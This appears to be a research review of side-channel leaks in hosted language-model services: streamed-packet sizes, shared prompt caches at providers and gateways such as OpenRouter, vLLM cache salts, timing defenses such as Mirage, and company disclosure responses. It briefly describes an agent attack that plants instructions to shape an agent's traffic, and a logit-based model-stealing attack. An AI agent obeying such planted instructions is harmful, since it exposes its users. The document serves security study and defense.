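In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that the Claude and Gemini websites grouped and padded their answers so heavily that an eavesdropper saw only packets of several thousand bytes. The two companies' APIs were much less protected, sending about two tokens per packet without padding. McDonald and Bar Or had measured larger groups on both companies' models, so the amount of grouping seems to vary by model or over time.

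Neither company appears to have announced padding for its API since then. Amazon's practice is even less clear, because Zhang and colleagues did not include its models. The Nova models' low scores in Whisper Leak predate the disclosure and may have had nothing to do with security.

There also appears to be no published retest of the services that did add protection. *SkillWatermark* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, describes the token-length attack of 2024 as "ineffective under current conditions" because of padding and grouping. This claim is about reconstructing text, and the paper cites earlier work for it. Its own attack plants instructions that make an agent's traffic follow a recognizable pattern, so the attacker doesn't need to train a classifier on natural traffic.

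The largest traffic study of 2026 does not settle the question either, because Pouryousef and colleagues ran open models on their own server, without a provider's padding, although their title refers to cloud services. Using 60,000 recorded conversations, they correctly identified the model, out of ten, 97.7% of the time and the type of request, out of six, 76.7% of the time. They used only 60 different prompts, each repeated 100 times per model, so the 76.7% figure may overstate how well the method would work on new prompts.

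They also recorded the encrypted traffic of teams of AI agents, which call a model many times while working on a shared task. They identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy, and could still detect the task from one agent's traffic alone. Padding each message would not hide the number or timing of these calls.

Microsoft recommends that people who don't want to depend on a provider's defaults avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, use a virtual private network (VPN), or choose a service that does not stream. A VPN sends all of a user's traffic through one encrypted connection, so an observer on the local network can't see which service the user has contacted. But it may not hide the pattern of the traffic, which researchers have long used to recognize websites through VPNs. Turning off streaming removes the sequence of messages, but the user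 waits longer for a response.

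## 2025 to 2026: isolating caches below the organization

By the end of 2025, most large providers kept a separate prompt cache for each organization or account, some because of the audit by Gu and colleagues. This protects organizations from each other, but not people who share an account, such as an application's users or a gateway's thousands of unrelated customers.

From May 2025, engine developers and providers offered ways to divide caches more finely. Nearly all of these work only if someone other than the provider sets them up.

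### vLLM's optional cache salt

vLLM is an open-source serving engine that companies use to run models on hardware they own or rent. On May 28, 2025, its developers published a security advisory warning that users of the same server could detect each other's cached prompts by timing. OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), a copy of the advisory in a database of open-source flaws, gives a score of 0.99 once eight tokens matched. This means that in 99 of 100 random pairs, the cached prompt would look faster than the fresh one.

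The developers rated the flaw as low severity, and OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) scores it 2.6 out of 10. The score is low because the attack is difficult, requires an account on the server and some action by the victim, and reveals only limited information. A general score can't reflect how sensitive the prompts on a particular server are.

GitHub reserved an identifier for the flaw on April 24, according to MITRE's official public record, *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025). The developers therefore probably knew about the flaw at least 34 days before they told users.

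The flaw affects versions before 0.9.0. The advisory links to one code change as the fix, and that change most likely added the cache salt. Sun and Xiao (2026) write in *Where the Savings Go* that vLLM lets operators add a salt to each request, and that the stated reason is timing attacks.

vLLM divides a prompt into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and computes a lookup key for each block from its tokens and the previous block's key. When a new prompt arrives, vLLM computes its keys in the same way and reuses stored blocks for as long as the keys match. A salt goes into the first key. Since every later key depends on the first, a different salt changes them all.

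Suppose two clinics share a server and both send the same 3,000-token treatment guideline. If the operator gives them different salts, their cache keys never match, so neither clinic can detect the other's prompt. A second doctor at the first clinic still gets a fast reply because requests from that clinic use the same salt.

Without salts, both clinics produce the same keys and share the cache. vLLM can't prevent this by itself because all the requests come from the operator's application, and it has no way to match them to clinics. Upgrading to version 0.9.0 therefore doesn't separate any caches until the operator changes the application to add a salt to every request. The application also has to choose the salts, because a clinic that set its own could copy the other clinic's.

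The software company Red Hat says on its page about the flaw, *CVE-2025-46570*, that any available mitigation falls short of its standards for ease of use, wide applicability or stability. This appears to be standard wording, but it fits here because each operator has to build the protection into an application.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang, another widely used open-source engine, has a similar option. It is unclear when SGLang added the option, whether vLLM's advisory played any part, and whether other engines, such as TensorRT-LLM and llama.cpp, offer one.

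Salts work well where operators use them. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested them against an attack that found the next token of a secret 92.4% of the time on an unprotected server. With salts, the attack never succeeded. But every part of the system has to apply the salt. Some operators keep cached prompts in a store shared by several servers, and Sun and Xiao cite a study in which the leak returned because such a store did not apply it.

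### Shared accounts at OpenRouter

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one API. By August 2026, it reported more than 10 million users and 200 trillion tokens a month. It normally sends users' requests to providers under its own accounts, but users can supply their own provider credentials instead.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether this arrangement undid the separation that providers had introduced. He ran the tests between November 12 and December 8, 2025, using a method adapted from Gu and colleagues. One account sent a 4,096-token prompt of random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 3,891 tokens. For each arrangement, he collected 250 measurements with these matching prompts and 250 with fresh prompts.

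To detect sharing, he looked for a timing difference that passed the same strict threshold as in the earlier audit, and he checked the number of reused tokens that some providers report with each answer.

| Provider and model | Direct access | OpenRouter's default mode | OpenRouter with customers' own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | No sharing found | 4.8% of probes reused another account's text | No sharing found |
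| Groq, gpt-oss-20b | No sharing found | 100% of probes reused another account's text | No sharing found |
| Fireworks, Qwen3 8B | No sharing found | Replies began after 386 milliseconds on average, against 428 for fresh prompts | No sharing found |

The difference between the last two columns suggests that OpenRouter's shared accounts caused the leak, because requests went through OpenRouter in both modes. The comparison is not conclusive because, as Sun and colleagues note, switching to customers' own credentials also changes other things, such as a request's route, computing capacity and scheduling.

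OpenAI's 4.8% is 12 of 250 probes. Fahey had decided in advance to count reported tokens as a detection only if more than half the probes reused text, so this result falls below his threshold. But the prompts were random, so no other customer could plausibly have sent the same 3,891 letters, and even a few matches show that two accounts shared a cache. He doesn't explain why the rate was so much lower than at Groq. OpenRouter may have spread its customers over several OpenAI accounts, or OpenAI may have sent many of the probes to machines that had not stored the text.

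The findings that caches were not shared are less certain. Timing did not reveal OpenAI's cache even within a single account, although the reported token counts showed that the cache was working. At Groq, cached prompts sent directly from one account got slower replies than fresh ones (0.77 seconds against 0.46). The evidence of isolation therefore comes mainly from token counts for these two providers, and from timing for Fireworks.

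Fahey tested only one model per provider and used random letters instead of the kinds of prompts real applications send. He also did not control for how busy the providers were or how quickly they cleared their caches.

### OpenRouter's response

Fahey told OpenRouter about the leak on November 14, 2025, two days after he began testing, and sent a draft of his paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, which was private at the time. He invited OpenRouter to view it but received no reply. The paper appeared at a security workshop in May 2026.

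The leak was still present in the summer of 2026. Sun, Xiao and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong tested 28 of the most-used closed chat models on OpenRouter. They chose the models from the rankings for the week ending August 1, 2026, before they knew any results.

| Result between two OpenRouter accounts | Models |
|---|---|
| One account could detect the other's prompts on at least one route | 12 |
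| No sharing on the route tested | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested | 4 |

The 12 models on which the researchers found sharing handled about a third of the tokens sent to these 28 models, and 7.1% of all OpenRouter's traffic. This doesn't mean 7.1% of traffic leaked, because they could not see how OpenRouter distributed other customers' requests. They also used only one pair of accounts, so another pair might have produced different results.

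They repeated Fahey's comparison on one route. Cache sharing occurred in all five trials that used OpenRouter's credentials and in none of the five that used customers' own credentials.

OpenRouter does not appear to have announced a fix. Its prompt caching guide explains how to increase reuse and where to find the number of reused tokens, but does not discuss whether customers share a cache. OpenRouter tracks each account's conversations so that it can send later requests to the same provider. This makes reuse more likely but does not separate one customer's text from another's.

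OpenRouter argues in *Is implicit caching prompt retention* that automatic caching is compatible with a customer's request not to retain data. It describes the stored values as temporary and "unavailable for inspection outside of the inference process". The two sets of tests show that another customer, though unable to read these values directly, could check whether particular text had been cached.

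Customers who want protection can use their own credentials. They then have to manage an account with each provider, and Fahey notes that they give up some of the convenience and pricing that attracted them to OpenRouter.

He also warns that an attacker might reconstruct other customers' prompts, though he did not attempt it. Sun and colleagues tried this with text they had planted. They recovered eight consecutive words in 258 requests on one commercial gateway's route to a Grok model, choosing each word from four known options. They estimate that recovering eight words from a 2,048-word dictionary would take more than 98,000 requests. Wider searches on real services failed because the requests did not reliably reach the same cache. They found no stable way to extract arbitrary text, so the practical risk is still mainly that an attacker could confirm a guess.

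### Gateways with more customers than caches

Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in OpenRouter and in five open-source gateways that companies can run themselves: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. None of the five tied a customer to a particular provider credential by default. When the researchers put two customers behind one credential, each could detect the other's prompts on all five gateways, with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

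Buying more credentials would not solve the problem, because three of the gateways chose a credential separately for each request. One customer's prompts would gradually spread to every credential's cache. An operator has to assign each customer a credential and stop the gateway from switching to another when a request fails.

Even a careful operator can create only a limited number of separate caches. At OpenAI, all credentials in an organization share a cache, and customers must ask OpenAI to create another organization. Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organization. A gateway with 10 million users and one Anthropic organization would have to put an average of 100,000 users in each workspace.

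The simplest remedy would be for providers to let gateways add a salt to each request, as vLLM does. Sun and colleagues found no provider that offered API customers a salt guaranteed to keep caches separate. Fahey similarly proposes that OpenRouter pass on a separate identifier for each user and that the provider keep a cache for each. He describes the leak as a gap in responsibility. Providers assume that everyone behind one account trusts each other, while gateways may not know how the providers' caches work.

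### Workspaces and per-user keys

Anthropic has narrowed its default cache sharing on some platforms. In autumn 2024, members of an organization shared a cache for Claude 3 Haiku. By August 2026, Anthropic's documentation described caches as separated by workspace, except on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud.

Anthropic does not appear to have linked the change to any disclosure. A company could want it for other reasons, such as keeping two departments' data apart.

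The change protects only organizations that use several workspaces, because staff in the same workspace still share a cache. A company that moves from Anthropic's own service to Bedrock would lose the separation between its workspaces, even if its prompts stayed the same.

Sun and colleagues confirmed this kind of separation at one unnamed provider. At a second unnamed provider, one team appeared to reuse text that a different team had sent. The researchers were more cautious about that result because they had not varied the settings that might explain it.

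OpenAI leaves it to developers to isolate caches below the organization level by setting an optional cache key. It advises that separate keys help prevent probing between users, but does not appear to have said what prompted this advice.

Such a key was originally a way to save money. OpenAI chooses a machine for each request by the customer's organization and roughly the first 256 tokens of the prompt, according to *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, its undated forum post about an earlier setting. If more than about 15 similar requests arrive in a minute, some go to other machines. Adding a value for the user helps group related requests on the same machine, where they can reuse each other's text.

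Different keys tend to separate users because they send the users' requests to different machines. But OpenAI has a limited number of machines, so requests with different keys can still reach the same one. Fahey therefore regards the key as only partial protection.

Sun and colleagues changed NewAPI so that it computed a key from each customer's identity and a secret, which prevented customers from choosing or copying keys. In three trials with a real OpenAI model, no customer could detect another's text, and every customer could still reuse its own. When two customers used the same key, sharing occurred in all three trials. With so few trials, however, the true rate of sharing between customers with different keys could be as high as 71%, by the usual 95% standard.

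Giving each user a separate key can also raise the developer's bill, because users may no longer share a stored copy of the application's instructions.

### The cost of separate caches

Providers and gateways lose more by separating caches when different customers often send the same text. Gu and colleagues expected little overlap between organizations. Coding assistants are an important exception, because everyone who uses the same one sends the same long instructions.

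Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of separate caches for this kind of traffic. They took 5,713 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, added the instructions of one of five public coding agents to the start of each, and calculated the price under typical caching discounts. Completely separate caches cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as a cache that everyone shared.

The increase was only 1.7% to 2.5% when customers shared a cache for the public instructions and had separate caches for everything after them. In the simulation, this arrangement exposed no private text. But the operator must know exactly where the public part ends. If an application inserts a customer's name or a retrieved document into its instructions, the operator must treat that text as private.

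These figures probably overstate the cost of complete separation for most services, because every simulated request began with one of only five long texts. But they show why a gateway that serves many users of the same coding tools has a strong financial reason to let those users share a cache.

### Why a hidden cache hit still shows

Gu and colleagues had suggested that a provider could keep a shared cache and hide matches by delaying the replies to cached prompts.

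In November 2026, Sun and Xiao showed that delaying the reply to a cached request does not fully hide the cache match, because other requests can still finish sooner. On the GPU they used, processing 4,096 tokens takes about 300 milliseconds. If the text of a request that long is already cached and three others are waiting behind it, the GPU can start on the next one about 300 milliseconds sooner. Those three requests finish early even if the provider holds back the first reply.

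An attacker could send those other requests, which need not contain the secret text and can come from different accounts. In one test on an otherwise idle vLLM server, all 16 requests waiting behind a 1,024-token match finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

Sun and Xiao measured how well an attacker could use this to tell whether a given text was in the cache. Their score is the share of cached texts the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of uncached texts the attacker wrongly calls cached, so guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. On one server running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

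The attack is harder on larger systems. With two or four servers, and in tests with other hardware and a larger model, Sun and Xiao could reliably detect only texts of about 4,096 tokens or more. The attack also fails if other customers' requests arrive at the wrong moment or the server has already cleared the victim's text. It can confirm a suspected text but not reconstruct an unknown one. Sun and Xiao did not test it on any commercial service.

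Random delays help little unless they are long. To reduce the score to 0.1 on an idle server, the provider would have to delay every reply by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the text and how the attacker arranged the requests. Other researchers have proposed sharing only text that a program judges harmless, but attackers can still detect any text that is shared.

Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit. If no customer can tell whether anyone else has sent a given text, customers cannot benefit from each other's cached text. Everything a customer observes, including the speed of each reply, must be the same whether or not someone else has sent the text, so another customer's cached text cannot make replies faster.

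If some leakage is acceptable, the amount allowed limits how much waiting time a customer can save. Let *ε* be the highest detection score an attacker can reach, *k* the number of other accounts that sent the text, and *R* the range of possible waiting times. The average time saved is at most *R* × *k* × *ε*. For example, if replies take between 0 and 10 seconds, five other accounts sent the text, and the score is 0.01, a customer can save at most half a second on average.

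With 100 other accounts, the limit rises to 10 seconds, which is the whole range, so it no longer restricts anything. The proof sets the tightest limit when few accounts have sent a text, as with a confidential contract. The limit is much looser for the instructions of a popular coding tool, which are also less sensitive.

The proof covers attackers who stay within ordinary rate limits, and victims whose later requests do not themselves reveal the secret. It also assumes that a model's processing time does not depend on the content of the text. This assumption excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network, although the attack worked on one such model.

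A provider could still keep the savings for itself by holding each reply until the time it would have finished without sharing and leaving the GPU idle in between. This would save some electricity but could not free the GPU to serve more customers. Because the provider can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, it would also have to add a small safety margin repeatedly. In one of Sun and Xiao's examples, these margins used up the time saved by a 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

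Sun and Xiao recommend separate cache salts for groups that don't trust each other, chosen by whoever knows where the boundaries are. If a provider shares cached text between such groups, they think it should make this an explicit option and state what the sharing may reveal.

This work explains why restricting the cache is the sounder choice, but it can't be why providers chose it, since most had done so well before November 2026. They already had a simpler reason to avoid hiding matches, which would also remove the speed and discounts they advertise.

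### Mirage's delayed replies

In a more optimistic paper, also published in November 2026, Yan and Zhang of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore claim that their defense, Mirage, provably limits what timing reveals while customers continue to share a cache.

Mirage relies on the fact that an attacker must try many continuations of the same opening to reconstruct unknown text. Someone trying to learn a patient's diagnosis might send the patient's record many times with a different disease at the end. A doctor using the record normally would not do this.

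Mirage counts the different continuations each user sends for each sensitive opening. By default, the first gets a normal, fast reply. If a second follows soon after, Mirage starts delaying that user's replies for that opening so that they take as long as a slow uncached prompt would. It delays every token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release several later ones in a burst. The GPU continues with other work during the delay.

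In tests on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Mirage reduced the success rate of the next-token attack from 92.4% to 0.2%. The success rate of an attack that recovered a patient's name and condition fell from 59.4% to 0.4%. Requests that Mirage treated as public slowed by at most 1.5%. For sensitive text on a smaller Llama model, a normal first request took 150 milliseconds, while requests during an attack took 418 milliseconds.

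The two papers reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions.

| | Sun and Xiao | Yan and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | To confirm that a known text is in the cache | To reconstruct unknown text after a known opening |
| Attempts needed | One | Many with the same opening |
| What can reveal a match | Any of the attacker's later requests | The replies to the attacker's guesses |
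| What the proof shows | Customers gain nothing from sharing if nothing leaks | Each delayed guess reveals little under stated conditions |

Yan and Zhang's guarantee depends on delayed replies looking almost the same as replies to uncached prompts, which they measure but do not prove. In their main test, a program that tried to tell the two apart scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the DeepSeek model, a more thorough test that examined the whole stream scored up to 0.63. The remaining difference is small, but a better program might find a larger one.

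The undelayed first guess is a more serious weakness when the attacker has only a few possibilities to check. The trader in the earlier merger example suspected a particular company and needed only one guess. Mirage also counts each logged-in user's guesses separately, so an attacker with 20 accounts could apparently make 20 undelayed guesses. Users who are not logged in share one count.

If an operator delays even the first request for sensitive text, an attacker can't use that request to test a guess. In Yan and Zhang's test, this raised a legitimate user's wait from 150 to 417 milliseconds and removed the cache's speed benefit. Sun and Xiao's proof predicts this trade-off.

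Mirage's suspicion score may also fall too quickly under the default settings. After two quick guesses, it returns to its threshold in about 138 seconds if the user makes no more. Yan and Zhang advise choosing a period longer than the cache is likely to keep the text, or long enough for rate limits to contain repeated guessing. According to Sun and Xiao, commercial providers say they keep cached prompts for about five minutes to 24 hours, so the default would be too short by the first standard.

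Mirage also leaves the GPU's schedule unchanged, so a match should still shorten the wait for requests queued behind it. Sun and Xiao tested an idealized defense in which the guess itself looked exactly like an uncached prompt, and they still detected cached text on vLLM and SGLang, with scores of 0.96 to 0.99. They did not test Mirage, and neither paper cites the other, but Mirage's design does not appear to prevent this attack.

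Mirage is therefore better suited to users who already have some trust in each other, such as doctors at one hospital who share patient records. It would make it much harder for one doctor to reconstruct a record piece by piece, but the hospital would have to accept that someone might still confirm a single guess. Separate salts give unrelated companies much stronger protection.

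## How fast and how openly companies responded, and why

Most companies that learned about the token-length leak in February 2024 fixed it within a month. AMD took about eight months to start releasing a fix for its GPUs, and OpenRouter does not appear to have fixed its shared caches. The companies also differed in how much they told their customers.

The table compares the five main disclosures. A company counts as having acted if it changed at least some of its products, services or documentation.

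| Disclosure | Companies told | Made public | Known to have acted | Default or option | Who announced the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | From September 11, 2023 | January 16, 2024 | 4 of 4 affected makers, AMD last | Default at three makers, option at AMD | The makers, partly through the researchers and CERT/CC |
| Token lengths | About February 1, 2024 | March 14, 2024 | 8 of 12 | Default at Cloudflare and on ChatGPT's website, mostly unknown elsewhere | Cloudflare for itself, the researchers for most others |
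| Shared prompt caches | October 2024, day unknown | February 11, 2025 | At least 5 of 8 | Default where known | The researchers |
| Stream topics | June 2025, day unknown | November 2025 | 4 of 11 | Default at OpenAI, Mistral and apparently Microsoft, unknown at xAI | Mistral and Microsoft for themselves, the researchers for xAI, OpenAI in developer documentation |
| Gateway caches | November 14, 2025 | May 2026 | 0 of 1 | Only an option that already existed | Nobody |

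Some of these counts depend on which companies are included. For token lengths, the 12 are the 11 companies whose services leaked or possibly leaked, plus Cloudflare, whose service was not among the 15 the researchers listed. Gu and colleagues told eight companies about the cache audit, but one, Anthropic, had no leak to close. For stream topics, the table counts the 11 companies that hosted the tested models. If it counted the 28 providers that McDonald and Bar Or say they notified, the share would be one in seven. They probably did notify more than 11, since they thank Meta, which hosted none of those models.

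The share of companies that acted fell from two thirds in early 2024 to about a third in 2025. The later attack revealed only a conversation's subject and was harder to stop completely, so the drop doesn't show that companies had become less responsive.

Companies that responded quickly were not always open about it. OpenAI closed its shared embedding cache in less than five months but does not appear to have told its customers. AMD was the slowest GPU maker to respond, but by July 2025 it had revised its bulletin 11 times and listed the driver each product needed.

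### Gaps in the record

Researchers wrote most of the accounts of how companies responded, and they could report only what companies told them or what they could measure. Trail of Bits heard about Qualcomm's fix five days before publication, but Qualcomm may have finished it much earlier, as Imagination had with its own fix.

Official records also have gaps. CERT/CC's note on the GPU leak lists Intel as unaffected but includes no statement from Intel, which never replied to Trail of Bits. The list omits Qualcomm, although CERT/CC names it elsewhere in the note as a maker of leaking GPUs. CERT/CC marks companies only as affected or unaffected, even after they fix a flaw. It last updated the note the day after publication, so readers must follow a link to AMD's bulletin to learn about AMD's fix.

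A company that never replied may still have fixed its service. Anthropic's chat website was padding answers by October 2025, but it is unclear when or why the padding began, so the table lists Anthropic among the four companies not known to have acted on token lengths.

The record also leaves out leaks that companies found and fixed themselves, and reports that never led to a publication. The five remaining cases are not independent, since OpenAI appears in three of them. They are too few to measure how much any one motive matters, but they can show where an explanation fails.

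### The cost of the fix

Companies might adopt only the fixes that add little overhead. Padding increases the data in a streamed answer by a little over a quarter, and Cloudflare turned it on for everyone. But AMD left off an isolation mode that can make some shared servers several times slower.

In January 2024, the news site SecurityWeek reported that AMD would not enable its planned fix by default. Customers had not yet had a chance to complain about the slowdown from the fix, so AMD must have based the decision on its own expectations.

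OpenAI padded ChatGPT's website in early 2024 but did not pad its API until August 2025. Cost doesn't explain the delay, because the extra data should have cost about as little for the API as for the website. Seven of the 11 companies in the stream-topic study are not known to have added any padding, although Cloudflare had published a working design 20 months before the study.

The difficulty of adding padding may depend more on compatibility with existing programs than on the price of the extra data. OpenAI writes the web page that displays ChatGPT's answers, so it can change the message format and the page together. But other companies' programs read answers from its API, and an unexpected field could break some of them. Mistral warned its customers about this risk when it added padding.

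Separating customers' caches would cost some companies more than others. Fahey notes that Google, like OpenAI, takes 90% off the price of reused input on some models. If a gateway separates its customers' caches, each customer's first request loses that discount, even when thousands of others have just sent the same instructions.

A provider that separates caches by organization usually loses much less, because two organizations rarely send the same long text. This may be why, according to Fahey, most providers now separate caches by account or organization, while OpenRouter's customers still share them.

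### Control over the whole system

A company can act faster if it doesn't need anyone else's help. Cloudflare runs the models on Workers AI and writes the software that sends their answers, and it says it "immediately rolled out a fix" there. Qualcomm and Imagination had to wait for other manufacturers to pass their fixes on to device owners.

OpenRouter had less control than any of them. It does not run the caches, so it cannot divide them itself. Sun and colleagues found no provider that offered gateways a reliable way to do so. OpenRouter could still have spread its customers over more provider accounts or warned them that they shared a cache.

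Apple is the clearest exception. It designs its own GPUs, writes the software that controls them and sells the finished devices, but in January 2024 a MacBook Air with an M2 processor still leaked data. Apple's statement to CERT/CC mentioned fixes only in its newest processors, although Trail of Bits had found that one older iPad also appeared to be fixed.

Cloudflare was an exception because it padded other companies' answers in AI Gateway without waiting for the providers that ran the models to do so.

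### Publication deadlines

Deadlines seem to have mattered in the GPU disclosure, where Trail of Bits heard about several fixes in the last week of an embargo it had already extended.

OpenRouter responded differently. Fahey sent it a draft of his paper in December 2025, five months before he presented the work, but Sun and colleagues still found shared caches in summer 2026. AMD also had no fix by the GPU deadline, and then missed its own target of March 2024.

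In other cases, the fixes may have determined the publication date. According to *What Was Your Prompt?*, the researchers went public after companies had confirmed that their systems were protected. McDonald and Bar Or delayed their paper until November 2025 so that willing companies could finish their fixes. When researchers wait for most companies to be ready, most fixes will come before publication, whether or not the deadline sped them up.

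Studies of ordinary software have many more cases to compare. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publishing a flaw made the company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, if a company had a 1% chance each day of fixing a secret flaw, it would have an even chance of fixing it within 69 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would have an even chance of fixing it within 28 days.

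The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, used data from Arora and colleagues to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 lasted before a fix. The plot did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. But a simple plot like this can mislead if the public and private flaws differ in other ways. For example, Arora and colleagues found that companies responded faster to more severe flaws. If researchers also tend to report the most severe flaws privately, private reporting will seem to speed up fixes more than it does.

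Their result may not carry over to hosted AI. It describes what happens after a flaw becomes public, whereas most of the known fixes to AI services came when publication was only a threat. The software in the study also ran on customers' own computers. When a flaw in such software becomes public, every customer without the fix is exposed, and customers can see whether the company has released one. An AI provider can fix its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything, so it should be able to act sooner. But its customers can't as easily tell whether it has, so they put less pressure on it.

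### Fixes that a company can advertise

Cloudflare's announcement also promoted AI Gateway and invited security researchers to join the company's program for reporting flaws. Cloudflare had more to gain from publicity than most companies because it was selling protection against others' leaks as well as reporting one of its own.

OpenAI did little to draw attention to its API padding in August 2025. As evidence of the change, McDonald and Bar Or cite an update to OpenAI's Python library whose title, "Adds gpt-5 and new api features", does not mention privacy.

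AMD had a practical reason to publish long tables about its fix, because administrators needed to know which driver to install and that they would have to turn the protection on. A wish to advertise doesn't explain this openness, since the fix makes AMD's own products slower.

### Harm to the company itself

Companies may act faster when a leak exposes their own secrets rather than their customers'. All five disclosures in the table mainly concerned users' data. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that instead exposed part of the provider's model. The attack was not a side channel, because it used the content of the API's answers rather than their timing or size.

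The attack targeted the model's last layer. To choose the next token, a language model first produces an internal list of *h* numbers, written **g**. It then multiplies this list by a large table of numbers, **W**, to get a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = **W** × **g**

The model's width, *h*, is much smaller than *l*. Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, have widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

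Every set of scores is a weighted sum of the *h* columns of **W**. If the width *h* were 2, an attacker who had the scores for two unrelated prompts could produce the scores for any third prompt by adding multiples of the first two. In general, this takes *h* prompts. The attacker therefore sends many random prompts and calculates how many sets of scores are needed to produce all the others, which gives the width. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 sets of scores were enough to find the width to within one or two.

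The same calculation also recovers **W**, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way. An attacker who has this layer still lacks most of the model, but the width gives a clue to the model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

Commercial APIs did not return scores for every token. OpenAI's API gave probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens of their choice. An attacker could raise an unlikely token's score until the token appeared in the results, then correct for the change to recover the original score.

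Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and helped check the results, and the researchers then deleted the data.

Before the paper came out in March 2024, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs so that the attack either failed or cost more. It is unclear how long either company took.

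OpenAI protected its own secrets within months of the model-stealing report, but a leak that affected its users apparently stayed open for longer. In January 2024, Carlini and Nasr, who both worked on the model-stealing paper, told OpenAI that the timing of its answers could reveal what users were discussing. Their paper on that leak, published in October, reports no fix.

This comparison supports the idea that companies put their own interests first, but hiding the timing of an answer was also harder than blocking the model-stealing attack. To hide the timing, OpenAI would have had to send tokens at a fixed rate, which slows the answer or adds traffic. It could block the model-stealing attack by changing how a few specialized API features worked.

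Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so both companies had someone who could explain the attack internally. Employing the researchers doesn't guarantee a quick response, however, since Microsoft employees discovered the stream-topic leak and Microsoft was the last of the four companies to finish its fix.

The token-length leak is the strongest evidence against this explanation. It exposed users' conversations and revealed nothing important about the models, yet OpenAI acted within about a month and paid the researchers. Harm to users and harm to the company also overlap, because a company whose chatbot leaks private conversations can lose customers.

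### Whether bug bounties cover side channels

Five companies used their bug bounty programs to pay or credit the researchers who reported the token-length leak. All five therefore accepted at least one side channel as a security flaw.

Companies may not accept every kind of side-channel report. It is unclear whether their written rules mention side channels, or whether a shared cache would qualify like a stream that leaks information. A cache shared within an organization may be working as the provider's documentation describes. Gu and colleagues, for example, did not treat the sharing they found in Anthropic's and OpenAI's chat models as a vulnerability, because both companies had documented it. Neither they nor Fahey mention a payment in their accounts of the disclosure.

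Microsoft's responses varied from one disclosure to another. It credited the researchers who found the token-length leak, and it rated the stream-topic leak as moderate and fixed it. But it told CERT/CC that the GPU behavior was "by design" and closed the case. CERT/CC lists Microsoft as unaffected, and Microsoft did not make the GPUs that leaked, so it may have meant that another company was responsible for clearing their memory. Microsoft did not explain its reasoning in its two-sentence verdict.

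### Quiet fixes in hosted services

The GPU leak is listed as CVE-2023-4969 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalog that gives each listed security flaw its own number so that companies, researchers and customers can identify it. The cache leak in vLLM also has a CVE number. Both flaws affect products that customers run themselves, and administrators can use the numbers to find out which versions are safe.

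The leaks in hosted services do not appear to have CVE numbers. The CVE catalog accepts flaws in such services, but providers have often not requested a number when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not need to act. It rated the stream-topic leak on Azure as only moderate, so the new policy did not require a number.

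Without an entry in the catalog, a customer may have no official record of what happened. Suppose a law firm used OpenAI's embedding model to index confidential contracts in 2024. The firm could learn from Gu and colleagues that strangers could detect cached text in autumn 2024. But it could not look up when the cache sharing began, when it ended, or whether OpenAI had checked for misuse.

Companies mostly announced the changes customers would notice. AMD's customers had to install a driver and change a setting. OpenAI's and Mistral's padding added a field that developers would see in every message, so both companies had to document it. OpenAI quietly fixed its embedding cache, which required no instructions for customers. Cloudflare was the main exception, because it widely publicized a change its customers would not otherwise have noticed.

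### Innocent reasons for delay and silence

A company with more serious flaws to repair could reasonably and in good faith put off fixing leaks through shared caches, token lengths and leftover GPU memory. Gu and colleagues could not extract unknown prompts from the shared caches they found. Cloudflare got very uneven results when it tried the token-length attack. An attacker can read leftover GPU memory with a program of fewer than ten lines, according to Trail of Bits, but must first get it running on the victim's machine.

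Priorities could also explain why OpenAI padded ChatGPT's website before its API. The website was simpler to change, and padding it protected many people at once. McDonald and Bar Or likewise say that companies responded differently to their report because they judged the risks and benefits differently, but they don't say which company made which argument.

Low risk is a better reason for a provider to respond slowly than to say nothing, because the provider usually doesn't know how sensitive a customer's prompts are. A leak that hardly matters to a recipe website could be serious for a hospital, and the hospital can take precautions only if it knows about the leak.

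Some companies may also have missed or forgotten a message. OpenRouter did not reply after Fahey invited it to view his code. It may have decided to ignore him, or an employee may have overlooked the invitation.

Delaying the announcement of a fix can protect users of other services. Cloudflare fixed Workers AI as soon as it learned of the token-length leak but waited to announce the fix until the researchers published their findings. An earlier announcement could have shown eavesdroppers how to attack companies that were still working on their own fixes.

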